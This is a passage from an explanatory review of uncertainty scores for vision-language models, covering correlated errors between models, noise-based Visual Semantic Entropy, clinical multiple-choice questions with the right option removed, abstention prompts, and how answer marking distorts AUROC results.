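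P(true) and the stated percentage are the only two of these scores that directly estimate $m(y)$, the probability that the given answer is acceptable. Neither is designed to fall just because other good answers exist, but both depend on the model's ability to judge its own answer. The average AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with at least 26 billion, while that of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy, and required far less computation. Stated percentages were much less useful, because about four-fifths of the readable ones were 100% whether or not the answer was right.

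Seifi and colleagues combined the low-compute scores by using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. They also ran the model again, allowing it to answer "unknown", and flagged every question that it answered that way. The combination took three passes and had an AUROC of 0.81 on short answers, 0.79 on single sentences and 0.74 on long answers.

Even the best scores leave a VLM answering far fewer questions than a perfect ranking would allow. If a share $a$ of all answers is right and at most a share $r$ of the answers kept may be wrong, a perfect ranking would keep all the right answers and add wrong ones up to the limit:

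$$\text{largest share kept} = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

Of the long answers, 55.6% were correct. If at most 20% of the answers kept could be wrong, a perfect ranking would keep 70% of the long answers, while the best score kept 36%. The corresponding figures were 78% and 51% for short answers, and 86% and 65% for single sentences.

Seifi and colleagues recalibrated each score by using labelled examples to convert it into a probability of error, but every score still had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13. Assigning every answer the average error rate did equally well. They attribute the remaining miscalibration to wrong answers that the models give confidently, which have low uncertainty on every score.

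## Wrong answers with low uncertainty

Seifi and colleagues found that recalibration did not eliminate VLMs' confident wrong answers. These answers correspond to case D of the worked example, where AU and EU are both close to zero, so no weighting or combination of the two will flag the error.

### Models that make the same mistake

Comparing a panel of models reveals an error only if some of the models avoid it or make a different one. If four models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of each other, all four fail together on 0.16% of questions. If they fail on the same questions, all four fail together on 20%. If they also choose the same wrong answer with certainty, epistemic uncertainty is zero on those questions.

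Real VLMs fall somewhere in between. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families (groups of models with related architectures) on three sets of questions about photographs. Models in the same family tended to make the same errors, so the 17 were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best single model was right. Taking a vote within each family and then a vote among the families raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 points.

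The weighting also affects epistemic uncertainty (EU). Suppose five versions of one VLM are certain that an image shows a sparrow, and one unrelated VLM is certain that it shows a robin. EU is 0.451 if each model gets equal weight, but 0.693, the maximum for two labels, if each model family gets equal weight.

It is less clear how often different model families make the same mistakes. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between the errors of different architectures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. However, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six questions on which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer while largely ignoring the image. These questions were selected for this behaviour, so they show that it happens but not how often.

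The evidence from text-only questions is more worrying, because different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

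At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so for most of the majority's errors at least one model disagreed and EU would have been above zero. But if 14 models put all their probability on one answer and the other model puts all of its probability on another, EU is only 0.245, whichever answer is correct. Disagreement between models can reveal a mistake that one model keeps repeating, as Hamidieh and colleagues found, but it is a weak signal when most of the models make the same mistake.

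### Confident readings of a misleading image

Semantic entropy depends on a model giving different answers when it answers the same question several times. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a VLM that called a bag in a photograph a "pouch" every time, so the entropy was zero. When they added slight noise to the photograph, the model also answered "bag" and "pocket".

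They suspect that the image embedding causes these low-uncertainty errors. If the embedding points strongly to one interpretation, the answer-token probabilities concentrate on it, and random sampling rarely produces a different answer.

One test of semantic entropy as an error score used VILP, a dataset whose harder images contradict the answer suggested by the question's wording. The researchers selected images that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and, as in Dropout Decoding, derived a distribution over words from each visual token. The average entropy of these distributions, the visual entropy, measures how uncertain the model is about the image itself. Because every answer was wrong, a good error score would be high throughout. Semantic entropy was high for the fifth of images with the highest visual entropy but low for the fifth with the lowest.

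Adding noise raised semantic entropy in the low group by 0.16 on average. The increases with Gemma 3 and a second dataset were 0.08 to 0.09, and one of them could be due to chance. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because a strong association between the question and a familiar answer could also make the output uniform. VILP's images are designed to trigger such associations, and many of them may not be ambiguous to a person.

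#### Noise and prototypes

The proposed remedy, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), works as follows:

1. Make ten copies of the image, each with different light noise.
2. Ask the same question about each copy, sampling one answer at temperature 1.
3. Group the answers by meaning, and in each group choose the answer closest to the others as its prototype.
4. Average the distance between prototypes, weighted by group size.

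If group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers and has prototype $p_k$, the score is

$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $d$ is a distance in meaning. Six answers of "pouch" and four of "bag", at a distance of 0.5, give $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.24$. Ten differently worded answers that all mean "pouch" give zero. VSE takes only one answer per copy, so it can't separate disagreement between copies from the randomness of sampling, and it yields no AU or EU.

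The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. VLMs-are-biased is another set of misleading images, and the other two datasets contain questions that need outside knowledge.

| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP | Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs-are-biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs-are-biased | Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |
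| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.703 | 0.715 |

VSE is ahead in every row, but its gain for Gemma 3 on VILP is negligible. Even at Qwen2.5-VL's 0.650, a wrong answer on VILP gets a lower uncertainty score than a right one about 35% of the time.

Most of the gain on A-OKVQA comes from the noise. Adding it to ordinary semantic entropy raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761, and the prototypes account for the rest. It is less certain that the noise probes ambiguity in the object the question is about. Huy and colleagues conclude that the relevant objects drive the score, because adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answers gave 0.791, while adding it only to the rest of the picture gave 0.752. But the prototype method scored 0.711 without any noise, so noise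 outside those objects still produced more than half of the improvement. VSE may partly measure how easily any disturbance changes the answer.

Huy and colleagues do not reword the question because rewording it changed the answers more than the noise did. That comparison depends on the amount of noise, and Liu and colleagues got larger gains from changing the text than from changing the image.

### When the right option is missing

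Leaving the right answer out of a multiple-choice question can lower a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.60, 0.36, 0.03 and 0.01, and the one with 0.60 is right. If the question omits that diagnosis and the model keeps the others in the same proportions, their probabilities become 0.90, 0.075 and 0.025. The entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.38, even though the model's answer is now wrong.

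Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*. They took 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight image types such as MRI and X-ray, and replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct". A model could still answer correctly by rejecting the other options. They tested 12 VLMs with eight uncertainty scores based on token probabilities, variation between ten answers, or both. Each score used only one model, so the study did not test disagreement between models.

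Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, but average uncertainty rarely rose and sometimes fell. The table shows six of the 12 models. Its AUROC values are for the negative log-probability of the chosen option's letter, which was among the best error detectors on the original questions for 11 of the 12. The figures for the altered questions are calculated from the changes that Fazla and colleagues report.

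| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right option replaced | AUROC, original | AUROC, right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | 0.720 | 0.601 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | 0.642 | 0.547 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 13.0% | 0.670 | 0.505 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 11.7% | 0.551 | 0.506 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | 0.636 | 0.484 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | 0.491 | 0.177 |

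For eight of the 12 models, the AUROC dropped below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have lower uncertainty than right ones. This is likely because the models chose an ordinary but wrong diagnosis as confidently as before, and had low confidence the few times they chose "None of the options is correct".

When Fazla and colleagues added the unusual option but kept the right answer, accuracy fell only slightly, by at most 6.8 points, and calibration changed little. When they replaced the right answer, ECE rose for every model and every score. The direction of this change is more reliable than the exact ECE values, because most of these scores are not probabilities and had to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

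#### Where the model is weakest

On the original questions too, the scores were least useful where the models made the most errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate of the 12, answered 69.3% of the MRI questions correctly, and its errors were easiest to detect on those questions. It was right only 34.2% of the time on endoscopy images and 32.3% on histopathology images, and no score exceeded an AUROC of about 0.60 on either.

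Fazla and colleagues correlated accuracy with AUROC across the eight image types for each of the 96 combinations of model and score. The correlation was at least 0.5 in 74 of them. They don't present the pattern as universal, because each correlation uses only eight points and the one for Molmo-7B with the letter-probability score was −0.50.

In their most encouraging result, the score on the original question helped predict which right answers would become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the AUROC was 0.80 when they only added the new option and 0.65 when they replaced the right one. A low score was some evidence that a right answer was stable, but Fazla and colleagues don't consider the score reliable enough to judge individual answers.

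### Damage to the image, the question or their match

An uncertainty score should at least rise when someone makes an input harder to interpret. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with photographs that blind people took to ask questions about their surroundings. Annotators had recorded why people's answers differed, and Wang and colleagues used these reasons to form groups of about 150 questions with a poor image, an unclear question, or a poor match between the two, such as a question that could refer to several objects.

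Semantic entropy distinguished these groups from clear questions fairly well. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.85 for poor images, 0.89 for unclear questions and 0.80 for poor matches. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was 0.81, 0.83 and 0.75. Poor matches were the hardest group to distinguish for eight of the nine models. Disagreement between the thinned images in Fang and colleagues' Dropout Decoding did much worse with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its AUROC was 0.23 to 0.35, which means disagreement was usually lower for the problematic inputs than for clear questions.

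Some of this success comes from differences in answer length. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of the questions with poor images, compared with 3% of those with clear images, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. Answer length alone detected the poor images with an AUROC of 0.87, better than semantic entropy's 0.77. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on repeated answers reached only 0.67. The problem varies by model, and for InternVL3.5-8B length was no better than guessing.

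#### Controlled damage

Wang and colleagues also edited clear inputs, for example by blurring an image or adding typos to a question, and counted how often each score rose. Sampled scores change even when the input doesn't, so they compared the result with the difference between two halves of the answers to the same unedited input.

Three scores based on repeated answers exceeded this sampling noise in 117 of 168 tests with edited images (70%), 61 of 120 with edited questions (51%) and 16 of 40 with edits to how well the image and question matched (40%). GPT-4o wrote the edits in the last category and nobody checked them, so some may have created no real ambiguity. Wang and colleagues rewrote questions about computer-generated scenes so that several objects fitted the description. The share of scores that rose was 28 percentage points higher than after a harmless edit.

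The damage can also make right answers wrong, and a rise in the score only weakly identifies these errors. On the computer-generated scenes, speckled noise turned 40.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's right answers about the objects' attributes into wrong ones. Across all the edits and models, the rise in the score separated answers that became wrong from the others with a median AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the score after the damage. About a third of the tests behind these medians had fewer than ten newly wrong answers, so the individual results are noisy.

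These tests concern uncertainty in the input, so they don't show what happens when the image is clear but the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it.

### Telling the model it may abstain

A model that has to choose from a list may guess even when it could have recognised the problem. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) added a sentence to the prompt telling VLMs to answer "unknown" if they could not classify an image confidently (*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, published in 2026 as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

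This worked well on ordinary photographs. The models sorted 1,000 ImageNet pictures into ten categories while Wang and Nalisnick added increasing amounts of noise. Accuracy fell steeply without the extra sentence, but models given it rejected more pictures as the noise increased and were much more accurate on the rest. They also rejected most pictures that belonged to none of the ten categories. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 98.6% of these, and 97.6% of its rejections were correct.

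Some models rejected far too many real heart tracings (ECGs). The test mixed 1,000 real tracings with 500 images of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it also rejected almost 900 of the real tracings. Qwen2-7B accepted hardly any random lines and rejected hardly any real tracings.

Galaxy classification failed in the opposite way. Volunteers had sorted telescope images by shape, and their disagreement showed which images were ambiguous. The VLMs were less accurate on images that volunteers disagreed about more, but allowing the models to abstain improved their accuracy only slightly.

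#### Caption diversity

An answer of "unknown" doesn't show how uncertain a model is, so Wang and Nalisnick looked for a score that would predict that answer. They had each model describe an image 20 times and used a text-embedding model to turn each caption into a vector. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of captions. For example, three captions with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2. Hamidieh and colleagues calculate AU in the same kind of way. The diversity score needs no labels and doesn't depend on the list of categories.

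For the noisy ImageNet pictures, diversity rose with the amount of noise and was higher for the pictures the models rejected. For the galaxies, diversity stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed, and so did the models' confidence in their answers, measured over repeated attempts.

Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models have learned too little about galaxies to detect the ambiguity. If so, a gap in what a model has learned can hide uncertainty in the data. An astronomer might hesitate over whether a faint smudge is a spiral arm, while a model that has not learned what spiral arms look like outputs "bright spot in a dark sky" every time. AU is then too low, and EU is zero regardless because there is only one model.

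### Errors created by the marking

Some apparent cases of confident error are right answers that the evaluator marked wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers, all with the same low uncertainty, and 20 wrong answers with higher uncertainty, so the AUROC is 1. If the evaluator rejects 10 of the right answers because of their wording, such as "European robin" instead of "robin", those 10 will look like confident mistakes and the AUROC will fall to 0.83.

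*Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models* (Zhu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) measured this effect on three clinical prediction tasks. One task, predicting where emergency patients would go next, included ECG images, while the other two used only text records. Two reviewers marked 450 predictions, and the study compared eight automatic marking methods with the reviewers' judgements.

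Exact matching, after normalizing details such as capitalization and punctuation, agreed best with the reviewers. It rejected 4 of 229 right answers and accepted none of the 221 wrong ones. Matching was easy here because the models chose from fixed lists of labels. A language model acting as judge accepted every right answer but also 16 wrong ones, all from the 30 that the reviewers had classed as invalid or uncertain. Language-model judges are common in tests of free-form answers, where exact matching isn't practical.

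Zhu and colleagues then kept 23,254 predictions and their uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the method used to mark answers as correct or incorrect. The largest effect was on a text-only task, where the AUROC of an uncertainty score called LogTokU fell from 0.586 with the language-model judge to 0.440 with BEM, a smaller model trained to compare answers. The AUROC of another score, Self-Certainty, fell only from 0.525 to 0.512, so LogTokU ranked above it with the judge and below it with BEM. On the task with images, changing the marking method shifted each score's AUROC by at most 0.033, but some of the differences between uncertainty scores in other studies are smaller than that.

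### Checking a low score

Anyone who relies on a low uncertainty score needs to know whether it comes from one model or several. A score from one model shows only that the model gives similar answers each time or assigns them high probability. With several models, the user can test them on questions with known answers and count how often the models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. The closer that share is to 100%, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. Adding a model from another family will usually help more than adding another version of the same one.

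The most direct check is to mark a sample of the answers with the lowest uncertainty scores. The sample should come from the kind of images the system will be used on, since results for MRI may not carry over to histopathology. A person should mark the answers, or at least review those that an automatic marker rejects. Small samples can mislead, since the true error rate could still be about 3% even if 100 low-uncertainty answers contain no errors.

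A user can also make questions with known answers harder by blurring the image in steps or by replacing the right option with "None of the options is correct". If accuracy falls but the uncertainty score stays flat, low scores in that domain are not evidence that the answers are right. If the score rises, the user can check whether answer length changes with it, because the score may only reflect refusals.

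To check a single important answer, the user can make several copies of the image, add light noise to each, and ask the question again for each copy. If the answer changes, that is a good reason to have a person look at the image. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model that has learned the wrong name for a species may repeat it for every copy.
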